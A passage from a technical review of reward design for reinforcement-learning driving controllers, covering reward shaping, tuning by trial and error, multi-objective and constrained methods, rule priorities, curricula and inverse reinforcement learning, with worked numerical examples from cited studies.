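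Knox and colleagues were confident that 13 of the 19 papers used shaping, and two more arguably did. The rewarded behaviours included passing other vehicles, avoiding lane changes and steering straight. A penalty for changing lanes, for example, discourages the car from moving away from a pedestrian who is behaving unpredictably. They examined eight of the 13 papers closely. None separated the shaping from the reward for outcomes, and only two acknowledged using shaping. In one of these two, on racing, the researchers noted that their cars did not take the best line because the reward kept them in the middle of the track.

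Lane-centring terms are still common. *A Comprehensive Review of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (Delavari, Khanzada and Kwon, 2025) lists the reward terms in about 100 papers that use the CARLA simulator. Based on a count of the review's references, 46 papers reward the car for staying close to a lane centre or planned path, or for pointing along it. Only 26 reward reaching the goal. In some of the 46, lane keeping is the task itself, so not all of them count as shaping.

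There is a way to add guidance without changing which policy is best. The designer chooses a function Φ, called a potential, that gives each situation a number. The shaped reward is then:

*r*′ = *r* + γΦ(next situation) − Φ(current situation)

When the agent adds up these rewards over a long drive, with the discount factor γ, each potential appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. Everything cancels except the potential of the starting situation:

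shaped return = original return − Φ(start)

In *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025) prove that potential-based shaping preserves the ranking of all drives that begin in the same way, not just which one is best. The proof assumes that drives never end. If a drive does end, the potential of its last situation also remains in the total reward, so the designer has to set that potential to zero.

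In this example, a follower starts 10 m too far back, the discount factor is 0.99, and the potential is −|gap error| / 10. The table compares the shaping reward from this potential with an ordinary penalty of |gap error| / 10 at every step. For simplicity, one car closes the gap in a single step.

| | Ordinary penalty, total | Potential-based reward, total |
|---|---|---|
| Car stays 10 m too far back | −100 | +1 |
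| Car closes the gap and keeps it | 0 | +1 |

The ordinary penalty gives the second car an advantage of 100, which may outweigh fuel, comfort or even safety. The potential-based reward gives neither car an overall advantage. It still helps learning, because the car that closes the gap receives the full reward of 1 immediately, while the other receives it gradually, at 0.01 per step.

This protection does not cover most lane-centring and gap bonuses, because they depend on where the car is and the agent collects them again at every step. A potential-based bonus depends on the change from one step to the next, so any reward for moving towards the target is offset if the car later moves away.

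The designer of a car-following reward has to decide what the tracking term is for. If the customer has asked for a 1.5 s time gap, holding that gap is an outcome and belongs in the reward at every step. If the gap is only a means to safety and road capacity, a potential-based shaping term would be less risky, but the reward would then need terms that measure safety and capacity directly. Knox and colleagues concede that the line between outcomes and shaping is not always clear in driving.

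### Missing terms and simple rewards

Removing every doubtful term is also risky, because an agent is not directly rewarded for improving an outcome that its reward function omits. Knox and colleagues judged that each of the ten reward functions they examined in detail omitted at least one outcome that matters in driving, though they call this judgement highly subjective. For example, one reward function penalised acceleration and travel time, which together might be taken to cover fuel use.

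The CARLA review gives a larger count for comfort and fuel, covering roughly 100 papers. Of these, 72 penalise collisions and 28 have at least one term that Delavari and colleagues classify under comfort. Most of those 28 penalise steering. Only nine have a term for jerk or braking, the parts of comfort that a car-following controller can affect. The review has no category for fuel or energy and includes neither among the rarer terms it describes. Its efficiency terms concern speed, progress and time limits. Many of these studies test whether a car can get through a simulated town at all, so the figures do not describe car-following research, where fuel terms are common.

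Distelzweig, Janjoš and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Self-Play and Scale*, compared a reward with few terms and one with many. They trained agents by self-play, in which copies of the same policy control all the cars in a scene. Each agent trained for 100 billion steps of 0.1 s, or more than 300 years of driving, in about 20 hours on eight graphics processors. The two rewards had these main terms:

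| Event | Simple reward | Complex reward |
|---|---|---|
| Reaching the goal | +1 | +1 |
| Collision | −(0.5 + 0.1 × speed) | −(3 + 0.1 × speed) |
| Leaving the road | −0.5 | −3 |
| Each comfort limit broken, per step | none | −0.05 |

The complex reward also had small terms for lane position, direction, speed, reversing and time.

The agent with the simple reward almost never caused a collision when it drove among copies of itself. Its rate of at-fault collisions was about ten times as high among cars that followed the Intelligent Driver Model, and did not improve steadily with further training. The agent with the complex reward showed the same pattern with a wider gap. The extra terms did not make the agent safer among unfamiliar drivers, which suggests that the traffic in training mattered more than the number of terms.

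The simple reward left a clear gap in comfort. Distelzweig and colleagues tested an agent trained with this reward on nuPlan's standard scenarios and on interPlan, a set of 80 harder ones. They compared it with PDM, a rule-based planner that generates 15 trajectories and scores them on compliance with traffic rules, progress and comfort.

| Planner | nuPlan score | nuPlan comfort | interPlan score | interPlan comfort |
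|---|---|---|---|---|
| PDM | 92.1 | 95% | 41.7 | 94% |
| Agent with simple reward | 67.2 | 39% | 42.1 | 11% |
| Both combined | 92.5 | 92% | 43.2 | 89% |

The combined planner uses PDM in routine traffic and switches to the learned policy only when every PDM trajectory would fail. Comfort then comes from PDM, which scores it explicitly. An agent trained only to arrive without crashing is not enough by itself for a controller that must also provide a smooth ride.

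*CaRL* (Jaeger et al., 2025), a paper on learning planning policies that scale, argues for simple rewards. Distelzweig and colleagues consider its planner among the strongest learned ones, but they found that a rule-based planner with 15 trajectories clearly beat it on nuPlan's standard scenarios. They take this as a sign that the scenarios are too easy, so the result is weak evidence about the reward.

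Both rewards in the self-play comparison fail the check on risk. The penalty for a crash at 10 m/s is 1.5 under the simple reward and 4 under the complex one. If a parked car earns nothing and the small terms are left out, driving breaks even at one crash per 2 route lengths under the simple reward and one per 4.5 under the complex one, or every 200 m and 450 m on a 100 m route. The agents drove far more safely than this because a crash also forfeits the reward for arriving, and a better driver still earns more. But under either reward, an agent that crashes every kilometre on such routes would still score higher by driving than by staying parked, even though it is too dangerous to be on the road.

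The comfort penalty is low enough that braking hard is still better than a collision, but it is higher for a gentler stop that still exceeds the limit of 3 m/s². Braking at 6 m/s² from 20 m/s takes 33 steps and incurs a penalty of about 1.7, compared with 5 for hitting something at that speed. Stopping from the same speed at 3.1 m/s² takes 65 steps and incurs a penalty of about 3.2, nearly twice that of the harsher stop, because the term counts the time spent beyond the limit and ignores how far the car exceeds it.

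### Tuning by trial and error

Few designers derive their weights from calculations like these. Eight of the research teams told Knox and colleagues how they had designed their rewards, and all eight had used trial and error. They wrote a weighted sum, trained an agent, watched it drive, and changed the weights or terms until they were satisfied.

Repeated tuning removes visible faults. Knox and colleagues found no catastrophic loopholes in the published rewards, such as cars driving in circles to collect the same progress reward again, and they suspect that earlier tuning had eliminated them. Less obvious loopholes can survive. To test for one, the designer takes a recorded drive with the unwanted behaviour, edits it as little as possible to remove that behaviour, and calculates the return of both versions. If the original has the higher return, the reward probably encourages the behaviour.

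Trial and error also fits the reward to the conditions used for tuning. A team may tune the weights in short training runs and then train the final agent for much longer, or tune them with one algorithm and then report that this algorithm beats the others. Tuning with a small network would not have revealed that the merging car stopped on the slip road. If the designer changes the reward to suit the algorithm, the final formula no longer represents the designer's original goal.

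Knox and colleagues accept trial and error in two cases. Designers may use it to adjust shaping that they keep separate from the true reward, and they may revise the true reward when watching an agent teaches them something about the goal. For example, if an engineer sees a car brake late and realises that this would frighten passengers, they have learned something about comfort and should add a term for it. Doubling the jerk weight because one training run went badly would not qualify, since the engineer has learned only about that run and not about the goal.

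*The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (Booth and colleagues, 2023) studies the problem experimentally and identifies overfitting and invalid task specifications as the dangers. As Muslimani and colleagues describe it, practitioners struggled to write a good reward even for a tiny game called Hungry-Thirsty. An agent moves around a grid of 16 squares with food in one corner and water in another. It can eat only when it is not thirsty, and at each step it has a 10% chance of becoming thirsty. The goal is to spend as little time hungry as possible. A large bonus for not being thirsty can make staying beside the water worth more than going to eat. A driving reward has many more terms that can interact in this way.

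### Comparing a reward with human rankings

Instead of training an agent for every candidate reward, a designer can ask people to rank some drives and check whether the reward ranks them in the same order. Muslimani and colleagues turn the agreement into a number, the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient:

agreement = (*P* − *Q*) / √((*P* + *Q* + *X*)(*P* + *Q* + *Y*))

*P* is the number of pairs of drives that are in the same order in the person's ranking and the reward's, and *Q* is the number in opposite orders. *X* is the number of pairs tied only in the reward's ranking, and *Y* is the number tied only in the person's. The result ranges from −1 for opposite rankings to 1 for identical ones.

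In one driving example, a successful drive earns 10, a parked car earns 0 and a crash earns −50. A fourth option succeeds 90% of the time and crashes 10% of the time, so it earns 4 on average. The reward function ranks this gamble above parking, but most people would rank it below. The two rankings agree on five of the six pairs, which gives a Kendall rank correlation coefficient of 0.67.

The coefficient counts every pair equally, however much is at stake, so a reward that accepts a crash in every tenth drive can still get a fairly good value of 0.67. Adding six ordinary drives that the reward ranked correctly would raise the coefficient to 0.96, with one of the 45 pairs still wrong. It is therefore best used alongside the checks on crashes and risk.

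The measure is better suited to choosing between weights for comfort and tracking. For example, three cars follow the leader, whose speed swings between 23 and 27 m/s. One holds a steady speed, one copies the leader exactly, and one drives optimally for an acceleration weight of 80. A passenger who cares most about smoothness would rank the steady car first and the copying car last.

| Acceleration weight | Order under the reward, best first | Agreement with the passenger |
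|---|---|---|
| 25 | In-between, copying, steady | −0.33 |
| 200 | In-between, steady, copying | 0.33 |
| 800 | Steady, in-between, copying | 1 |

The designer can compute this without training anything. But three drives aren't enough to determine the weight, since every weight above about 290 agrees perfectly with the passenger's ranking. To distinguish a weight of 300 from one of 3,000, the designer would need the passenger to rank drives that are more similar.

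Safe shaping doesn't change the coefficient as long as the drives in each pair start the same way, which in car-following means with the same gap and speeds. Muslimani and colleagues also advise choosing drives that differ in kind, because errors in how a reward scores emergencies won't show up in a set of only calm motorway drives. In Hungry-Thirsty, 12 trajectories gave nearly the same ranking of rewards as 1,200, though traffic is more varied and would probably need more.

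Muslimani and colleagues tested the measure with 11 people experienced in reinforcement learning. In each round, a participant saw two reward functions for Hungry-Thirsty and an expert's ranking of 12 recorded games, then chose the reward function that better matched the ranking. The researchers then trained agents on both reward functions to see which produced better play.

| Help given | Better reward chosen | Average time |
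|---|---|---|
| None | 65% | 661 s |
| Coefficient | 93% | 334 s |
| Coefficient and a plot of the rankings | 95% | 393 s |

Without help, more than half of the participants did no better than chance, although three chose correctly every time. The improvement in choices was statistically significant, but the difference in time was not, and the times don't include ranking the games. *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (2026) extends the same measure from tuning rewards by hand to learning them.

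Muslimani and colleagues generated the expert's ranking from the game's true score, so it contained no mistakes or changes of mind. Passengers who rank car rides are less consistent. They also disagree with each other about jerk, so a reward that matches one passenger's ranking perfectly may match another's poorly.

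## Alternatives to one fixed set of weights

No single set of weights suits both a passenger who minds jerk and one who doesn't. The best balance can also change with the traffic or the price of electricity. Researchers have therefore tried several alternatives to one fixed set.

### Training for many trade-offs at once

The simplest option is a separate reward for each driving mode, as in *An LLM-Explainable DRL Framework for Passenger-Directed Autonomous Driving* (2026). In its comfort mode, the car-following part of the reward is:

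2 × time-to-collision score + 1.5 × headway score − jerk²

A jerk of 2 m/s³ subtracts 4 from the reward, while driving exactly at the speed limit adds only 1.5. The passenger picks the mode, but the designer chooses each mode's weights, and the passenger can't select a setting between modes.

Multi-objective reinforcement learning produces policies for the trade-offs between the modes. The agent receives a vector reward, with one number for each aim, and the designer doesn't fix in advance how to add them up. A policy is on the Pareto front if no other policy is at least as good on every aim and better on at least one. The convex coverage set contains a best policy for every possible set of weights, so it is usually smaller than the front.

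Pathare, Laine and Chehreghani (2026), in *Preference-Conditioned Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Tactical Decision Making in Heavy-Duty Vehicles*, used this method for a simulated 44-tonne electric truck on 3 km of three-lane motorway. The truck chooses a time gap, a speed change or a lane change, as in the 2024 truck study. The reward has three parts, all in euros:

- safety: €4.41 for arriving and −€1,000 for a collision
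- driver time: −€50 per hour
- energy: −€0.50 per kWh

The policy network takes the weights as an input, along with the positions and speeds of nearby vehicles. It gives every possible action three scores, one for each aim, and the weights combine them into one. The critic likewise predicts three separate returns. Training runs as follows:

1. The agent trains on safety alone.
2. The algorithm looks for weights at which the best policies so far tie.
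3. It estimates at which of these weights a new policy could improve most.
4. The agent trains for 10,000 steps, about half of them with the new weights and the rest with earlier ones.
5. The algorithm discards any policy that another one beats, and returns to step 2.

Ties are useful because the known policies are weakest at the weights where they tie. Suppose one policy costs €1.65 in energy and €2.12 in driver time, and a faster one costs €2.35 and €1.80. They tie when energy has a weight of 0.31 and time 0.69. A policy between the two might beat both at those weights.

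The estimate in step 3 is less reliable. It assumes that in each situation the truck could take whichever action any existing policy is most likely to choose, but a policy can be very likely to choose a bad action. Pathare and colleagues describe the method as heuristic.

After 100 rounds, they tested the network with 500 evenly spaced sets of weights, on five drives each. The table shows four of the 19 policies on the front for an empty road. The last row shows the best constant speed according to their cost formulas.

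| Policy | Average speed | Energy | Driver time | Total cost | Arrived |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crawling | 1.6 m/s | €0.16 | €2.79 | €2.95 | 0% |
| Lowest energy among those that arrived | 19.0 m/s | €1.63 | €2.20 | €3.83 | 100% |
| Cheapest among those that arrived | 21.2 m/s | €1.76 | €1.98 | €3.74 | 100% |
| Fastest | 23.0 m/s | €2.35 | €1.80 | €4.15 | 100% |
| Calculated optimum | 24.04 m/s | €1.95 | €1.73 | €3.68 | – |

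The cheapest policy that arrives comes within 2% of the calculated cost, but it drives about 3 m/s slower than the calculated speed. Matching the cost is easy because cost changes little with speed near the optimum. By the same formulas, a constant 21.2 m/s costs only 4 cents more than the optimum. The fastest policy is closer to the calculated speed but costs €0.47 more than the calculated cost. Pathare and colleagues suggest that small variations in speed raise its energy use. Speeding up may also add to the cost, since taking this truck from 20 to 23 m/s uses about €0.39 of electricity, which a constant-speed calculation leaves out.

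They excluded every policy that crashed, because an early crash makes a drive look cheap. A truck that crashes after 10 s has used only 14 cents of driver time. Five drives are a weak check, though, because a policy that crashes in one drive out of ten has a 59% chance of completing all five without a crash. Limited driver time also kept the crawling policies on the front. A drive ends after 200 steps, so a truck that never arrives is charged for less than three and a half minutes of driver time. In medium traffic, only half of the 22 policies on the front arrived in all five drives.

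Someone still has to choose the weights, and discounting distorts equal weights even when every reward is in euros. The discount factor is 0.98 per step, so the €4.41 for arriving after 142 s is worth about €0.25 at the start. With discounting, the cheapest successful trip loses about €0.99, while crawling loses only €0.72. Driving normally becomes the better choice only when arrival has roughly twice the weight of the costs, so the weights partly correct for discounting instead of reflecting what the operator wants.

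The method is more convincing when prices change. If electricity doubles in price, the best constant speed falls from 24.0 to 19.1 m/s. The operator can double the energy weight without retraining, and the cheapest successful policy in the tested set becomes one that averages 19.6 m/s. Picking a tested policy from a list is safer than trusting the network's policy for arbitrary weights. In medium traffic, the best learned policy for each of 50 sets of weights earned 0.34 on average, while the policy that the network produced for those weights earned −0.30, with an uncertainty of about 0.4.

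Comfort isn't among the three aims. With comfort as a fourth, mapping the Pareto front at the same spacing between sets of weights would take about 5,500 sets instead of 500, and the front would be harder for an operator to read.

### What a weighted sum cannot find

Training on every possible set of weights can still miss useful policies. Suppose three policies have these costs:

| Policy | Fuel | Discomfort | Weighted cost, fuel 0.3 | Weighted cost, fuel 0.5 | Weighted cost, fuel 0.7 |
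|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economical | 0 | 10 | 7 | 5 | 3 |
| Middle | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Comfortable | 10 | 0 | 3 | 5 | 7 |

The middle policy is on the Pareto front because neither of the other two beats it on both costs. Both of its costs are 6, so its weighted cost is 6 for any two weights that add up to 1. But for any such weights, at least one of the other policies has a weighted cost of 5 or less, so minimizing the weighted cost never selects the middle policy.

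Alternating between the other two policies from ride to ride gives an average of 5 for both fuel use and discomfort, which is better than the middle policy on both counts. A defender of weighted sums can therefore argue that nobody needs the middle policy. This is right for a fleet's fuel bill, because the owner pays the total. But a passenger who takes one ride gets a discomfort of either 10 or 0. If harm grows with the square of discomfort, alternating causes an average harm of 50, compared with 36 for the middle policy.

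Based on the truck results, a fleet in which nine trucks out of ten follow the cheapest successful policy and the tenth crawls would have average costs of €1.60 for energy and €2.06 for driver time. Both are lower than in a fleet where every truck averages 19.6 m/s, but a tenth of the loads would never arrive. The weighted sum avoids this outcome only if it also includes a large enough reward for arriving.

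A designer can select the middle policy by scoring each policy on the larger of its fuel and discomfort penalties and choosing the lowest score. The middle policy scores 6 and the others score 10. The designer can also limit discomfort to 7 and choose the policy that uses the least fuel within that limit, which is again the middle one.

### Limits enforced by a multiplier

Constrained reinforcement learning maximises the return while keeping some average cost, such as discomfort, below a limit. The usual method subtracts the excess from the reward, with a multiplier that works like a weight and adjusts itself during training:

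- training objective = return − multiplier × (cost − limit)
- new multiplier = old multiplier + step size × (measured cost − limit), but never below zero

*Adaptive Autopilot* (2024) uses this approach for a driving agent with one reward for human-like driving and another for comfort. The multiplier rises while the agent breaks the limit, so that the limit takes priority over the reward, and falls again once the agent is within the limit.

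The follower from the earlier worked example shows how this plays out. Its leader's speed swings between 23 and 27 m/s every 20 s. With a multiplier of zero, the best response has a mean squared acceleration of 0.162 (m/s²)². Suppose the limit is 0.060 and the step size is 200. If the agent finds the best response after each update, the multiplier rises to 20, then to 32, and settles near 80. The designer has chosen a limit, and training has found the weight that meets it. In other traffic, the same limit leads to a different weight:

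| Leader's cycle | Final multiplier | Mean squared acceleration | Mean squared gap error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 s | 20 | 0.060 | 2.0 m² |
| 20 s | 80 | 0.060 | 3.1 m² |
| 60 s | 0 | 0.021 | 0 m² |

A limit is easier to discuss than a weight because it has a physical meaning. For example, a designer could use the comfort ratings that de Winkel and colleagues collected to set a limit on peak acceleration. But the agent gets no reward for driving more smoothly than the limit requires, so comfort has no effect on its driving in the 60 s cycle. To encourage further improvement, the designer must also add a weighted comfort term.

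The limit also applies only to the average across training drives. If half of the drives have a 10 s cycle and half a 60 s cycle, a single multiplier of about 13 brings the average to the limit of 0.060. The rougher drives then have a mean squared acceleration of 0.099, 65% over the limit, while the gentler drives are far enough below it to offset the excess.

Like any other weight, the multiplier can fail to select a compromise policy. In the example with three policies, a limit of 7 on discomfort should lead to the middle policy. But when the multiplier is below 1, the agent learns the economical policy, which exceeds the limit, so the multiplier rises. Once it is above 1, the agent switches to the comfortable policy and the multiplier falls. Training can alternate between the two, and a mixture of 70% economical and 30% comfortable rides meets the limit on average while exceeding it in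 most rides.

When limits hold only on average, one remedy is to use a separate multiplier for each situation. *A Risk-Sensitive and Uncertainty-Aware Decision-Making and Control Framework* (2026) describes a method that does this, called feasible actor-critic. In *Safety Reinforced Model Predictive Control (SRMPC)* (2025), a neural network learns this multiplier for automated driving. The multiplier is zero where the car is safe, is finite at the edge of the limit, and grows without bound where no action can satisfy the limit. The method treats any value above a threshold as infinite. The multiplier therefore also indicates how dangerous a situation is. However, the network has to estimate it correctly in rare situations, where it has the least data.

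A designer can also enforce limits outside the reward. *A Risk-Sensitive and Uncertainty-Aware Decision-Making and Control Framework* describes a safety layer that replaces an unsafe action with the nearest one that a learned linear model predicts to be safe. Pathare and colleagues block lane changes when the gaps are too small, using a formula that accounts for the 4 s a lane change takes. Training without this filter produced fewer collision-free policies on the Pareto front.

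Strict limits still involve trade-offs. A comfort limit that prevents hard braking in an emergency can make driving less safe, and so can a comfort weight that is too large.

### Strict priorities

Some aims seem too important to trade for others, whatever the weights. *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (Censi, Slutsky and colleagues, 2019) puts such aims in a priority order, an approach its authors used on self-driving cars at nuTonomy. Each rule in a rulebook measures how badly a drive violates it. The order can be incomplete, so some pairs of drives may be unranked until the designer adds more priorities.

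*Rule-based Evaluation and Optimal Control for Autonomous Driving* (2021) gives a procedure for ranking any two drives by the most important rule that each one violates. The drive whose rule is less important ranks higher. If the two rules have equal priority, the drive with the smaller violation ranks higher.

When rules are strictly ranked, the smallest violation of a higher rule outweighs any violation of a lower one, which no finite weights can reproduce in every case. For example, if keeping a time gap of at least 1 s ranks above keeping braking below 2 m/s², a drive in which the gap briefly dips to 0.95 s ranks below one that keeps the gap by repeatedly braking at 5 m/s². Strict ranking makes sense for collisions, but it balances tracking against comfort poorly. If zero gap error ranks first, comfort matters only when two drives have exactly equal gap errors, which almost never happens.

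Giving the higher-priority rule some tolerance solves this problem. Behind the leader with the 20 s cycle, a first rule that allows gap errors of up to 2.5 m and a second rule to drive as smoothly as possible produce the same driving as an acceleration weight of 80. The designer has to choose a tolerance instead of a weight, and the two lead to different driving only when the traffic changes.

*ScenicRules* (2026) adjusts the order of its rule groups to match people's judgements of which drives are better. The algorithm tries swapping each pair of groups, keeps the swap that most improves agreement with those judgements, and repeats until no swap helps. With ten groups, each round tests only 45 of the 3.6 million possible orders, so the search can stop at an order that isn't the best. Another version swaps only neighbouring groups, which keeps each change small.

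Priorities are also hard to use in reinforcement learning, because training needs a single number to maximise. *Lexicographic Descent* (2024) converts a fully ordered rulebook into one formula with adjustable parameters, which a gradient-based optimiser can handle. These parameters are another form of weights, but they serve to preserve an order that the designer has already chosen.

### Changing the weights during training

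A designer who knows the final weights may still want to start training with easier ones. In *CORAL*, Saleem and Kim (2026) trained an agent to drive through a town in the CARLA simulator, with traffic lights but no other traffic. Over five stages, the routes became longer, the rules for ending a failed drive became stricter, and the weights changed. The table gives three of the stages.

| Stage | Route length | Progress | Route following | Safety | Smoothness | Traffic rules |
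|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10–20 m | 1.00 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0 |
| 2 | 40–70 m | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 100–150 m | 0.75 | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.30 | 1.00 |

To separate the effects of the two schedules, Saleem and Kim trained four agents for 500,000 steps each and tested them on the same 100 long routes. If an agent trained without the reward schedule, its reward stayed at the stage 4 settings, and if it trained without the route schedule, its routes did.

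| Reward changes by stage | Routes lengthen by stage | Reached the goal | Average share of route covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 99% | 96.4% |
| Yes | No | 90% | 90.2% |
| No | Yes | 72% | 89.8% |
| No | No | 55% | 87.1% |

All four agents finished training on the same reward, so the differences come from how well they learned, not from the final reward. Changing the reward by stage raised the success rate by 27 to 35 percentage points, while the staged rewards in the 2024 truck study produced no gain this large. But each result comes from a single training run. The reward schedule also changes the target speed and the size of the reward for arriving, so the gain may not come from the weights alone.

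The experiment also provides little evidence about comfort. The weight on smoothness triples during training, but none of the reported measures covers acceleration or jerk. The reward has no energy term.

A schedule can't correct a flaw in the final reward either. In tests across eight towns, the trained agent ran 347 of the 986 red lights it met. The reward for reaching the end of a 125 m route in the last stage is 1,300, and the penalty for running a red light is 8. With a discount factor of 0.99 per 0.05 s step, the arrival reward is worth 174 at a light 10 s from the goal, and waiting 10 s for green reduces that to 23. The reward function also includes a bonus for stopping and setting off correctly, but it would have to be large to make up the difference.

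The designer has to set 25 weights instead of five and decide when each stage begins. Saleem and Kim scheduled the stage changes in advance, at 60,000, 150,000, 250,000 and 350,000 steps, whether or not the agent had mastered the previous stage.

### Changing the weights on the road

An MPC controller can use new weights at its next optimisation, so a learned policy can adjust them while the car drives. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Tuning of Adaptive Model Predictive Control*, by Hamadeh, Abdelkarim and colleagues, applies this to a simulated ACC system. The MPC cost combines energy use with penalties for falling too far behind, changing the driving force abruptly and braking. One agent sets the weights on distance and braking, and another chooses how many steps ahead the controller plans.

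The agents can change the weights only within fixed bounds. A poor output from either network may still make the ride worse, but the MPC always keeps a minimum gap, which was 4.5 m in the tests.

Hamadeh and colleagues trained the agents on a 6.5-minute recorded drive and tested them on a different one lasting 14.5 minutes. The table compares the agents with an MPC that used fixed settings.

| Change compared with fixed settings | Training drive | New drive |
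|---|---|---|
| Tracking | 17.1% better | 16.4% better |
| Peak jerk | −2.6% | −2.2% |
| Jerk level exceeded a quarter of the time | +3.9% | +5.7% |

The tracking gain persists on the new drive. Hamadeh and colleagues also report no harm to energy efficiency, but they give the figures in seconds, which don't show how much energy the car used. The claim of a smoother ride is weak too, because the peaks fell slightly while jerk rose in the more active parts of the drive. The car tracked better by following more closely, and a fixed controller with a larger distance weight might do the same. Hamadeh and colleagues didn't compare their system with the best fixed settings, so the test doesn't show that changing the weights during a drive is necessary.

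The planning horizon may matter more than the weights. The agent can at most double the weight on distance, and in the worked example much larger changes had only modest effects. It can also choose a horizon of 5 to 9 steps, or 0.5 to 0.9 s if the MPC uses the simulation's time step. The MPC of Lin and colleagues needed a much longer horizon, 2.8 s, to come close to the lowest possible cost in one test.

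The designer's preferences have moved into the reward that trains the two agents:

reward = *A* × exp(−(power² / 2σ₁² + jerk² / 2σ₂² + distance error² / 2σ₃²))

Hamadeh and colleagues set σ to 2.75 for power use, 0.73 for jerk and 9.25 for distance error, the standard deviation of each under an ordinary controller. These values act as weights, so a jerk of 1 m/s³ counts as much as a distance error of 12.7 m. Because the reward is exponential, the gain from reducing jerk also depends on the other two terms. With no power use or distance error, eliminating a jerk of 0.73 m/s³ adds 39% of the maximum reward. With a distance error of 28 m, it adds only 0.4%, so the agents have little incentive to reduce jerk while the car is catching up.

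Yan, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Multi-Objective Predictive Cruise Control With Digital Map*, describe a controller that recomputes the weight between fuel and trip time without any learning. At each step, it uses a map of slopes and speed limits to plan the next stretch of road twice, once for the least fuel and once for the least time. The two minima define an ideal point that no real plan can reach. The controller divides each cost by the range between its best and worst values on that stretch, then picks the plan closest to the ideal point.

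In the example with three policies, this kind of distance selects the middle one, which is 8.5 from the ideal point, compared with 10 for the others. When Yan and colleagues analyse their method, they replace the distance with a sum of absolute differences and treat the two as similar. The sum is an ordinary weighted objective, and it would reject the middle policy because its total is 12, higher than the others' 10.

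In a simulated drive with changing speed limits, the controller used 2.9% less fuel than one with weights tuned in advance. Both took the same time, so the comparison is fair, although comfort was not an objective. The designer no longer sets a weight directly, but dividing by the ranges makes the largest possible fuel saving on each stretch count as much as the largest possible time saving. The value placed on saving a minute therefore changes from one stretch to the next, even if the driver is equally hurried throughout.

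A controller that could plan the whole trip at once would normally do better with a constant weight on time, because it could save time where doing so takes the least extra fuel. Changing the weights probably helps because the controller plans only a short distance ahead. In another of Yan and colleagues' simulations, extending the planning horizon from 50 to 200 m cut fuel use by 9.2% and lengthened the trip by 1.1%.

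## Learning the reward from drivers and passengers

The alternatives to fixed weights still require the designer to choose something, such as a limit, a tolerance or an order of priority. Drivers and passengers make these trade-offs all the time, so researchers have tried to infer a reward from how people drive, or from which of two drives they prefer.

### Finding weights that explain a drive

Inverse reinforcement learning uses recorded drives to infer a reward function under which those drives score well. The designer usually lists the features that might matter, such as squared gap error and squared jerk, and the algorithm finds their weights. The survey *Trends in Motion Prediction Toward Deployable and Generalizable Autonomy* (2025) dates the first formulation to 2000.

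The problem has no single answer. With every weight at zero, all drives score the same, so the recorded drive is as good as any other. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026), a textbook, notes that infinitely many reward functions could explain the same behaviour. The usual remedy, maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning, assumes that drivers make small mistakes often and large ones rarely:

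probability of a drive ∝ exp(−(*w*₁ × squared gap error + *w*₂ × squared jerk))

The algorithm looks for the weights that make the recorded drives most probable. *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* (2026) gives the gradient for this search, which is simply the difference between the driver's features and the model's. For a cost, each update is:

new weight = old weight + step size × (model's feature − driver's feature)

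If the model's drives have more jerk than the driver's, the jerk weight rises. The search ends when the features match.

Suppose a driver follows the leader from the earlier worked example, whose speed swings between 23 and 27 m/s every 20 s. The table compares this driver with the best possible drive under each of several jerk weights, with the gap weight fixed at 1.

| | Mean squared gap error | Mean squared jerk |
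|---|---|---|
| Recorded driver | 3.0 m² | 0.0060 (m/s³)² |
| Jerk weight 200 | 0.4 m² | 0.0119 (m/s³)² |
| Jerk weight 800 | 3.0 m² | 0.0060 (m/s³)² |
| Jerk weight 2,000 | 7.6 m² | 0.0024 (m/s³)² |

A jerk weight of 200 produces twice the driver's jerk, so the algorithm raises the weight. At 800, both gap error and jerk match the driver's. A distracted driver might have more gap error and more jerk than the best drive for any weight. The full method can still match that driver by shrinking both weights, which makes poor drives more probable.

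### Two drivers on a real road

Ozkan and Ma (2021), in *Personalized Adaptive Cruise Control and Impacts on Mixed Traffic*, applied feature matching to field recordings of two people who each followed another human driver. They had four drives per person and used three for learning and one for testing. They cut the drives into three-second segments and, like the example, compared the driver with the best drive for each set of weights. Their cost has four squared terms:

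- acceleration
- the difference between the car's speed and its highest speed in the segment
- the difference between the car's speed and the leader's
- gap error, where the desired distance is 5 m plus the driver's shortest recorded time gap multiplied by the speed

| | Driver 1 | Driver 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Weight on acceleration | 0.989 | 0.970 |
| Weight on highest speed | 0.064 | 0.055 |
| Weight on the leader's speed | 0.962 | 0.867 |
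| Weight on gap error | 0.112 | 0.132 |
| Position error in the test | 0.94 m | 0.69 m |
| Speed error in the test | 0.72 m/s | 0.45 m/s |

The fit is close, but the test was probably easy. In training, every segment starts from the driver's actual position and speed. If the test segments do too, the errors have only three seconds to grow. Ozkan and Ma also do not report the error of a simple baseline, such as a car that copies its leader's speed.

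The two sets of weights are nearly the same, with driver 2's weight on gap error only 20% higher relative to acceleration. Ozkan and Ma simulated a controller for each driver, followed by three identical simulated human drivers. The average of the four gaps was 25.8 m with driver 1's controller but 21.4 m with driver 2's. If the three simulated human drivers kept similar gaps in both cases, driver 2's controller must have followed about 18 m closer than driver 1's. A 20% difference in one weight is unlikely to cause that. The more likely cause is the desired time gap, which Ozkan and Ma measured directly and did not learn as a weight.

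A single set of weights may also describe one person poorly. Ozkan, Rocque and Ma (2021), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Based Stochastic Driver Behavior Learning*, recorded a driver 30 times in each of nine simulator scenarios and found that the driver's speeds and accelerations varied widely within the same scenario. They therefore fitted separate weights to each three-second segment and used the distribution of those weights to describe the driver.

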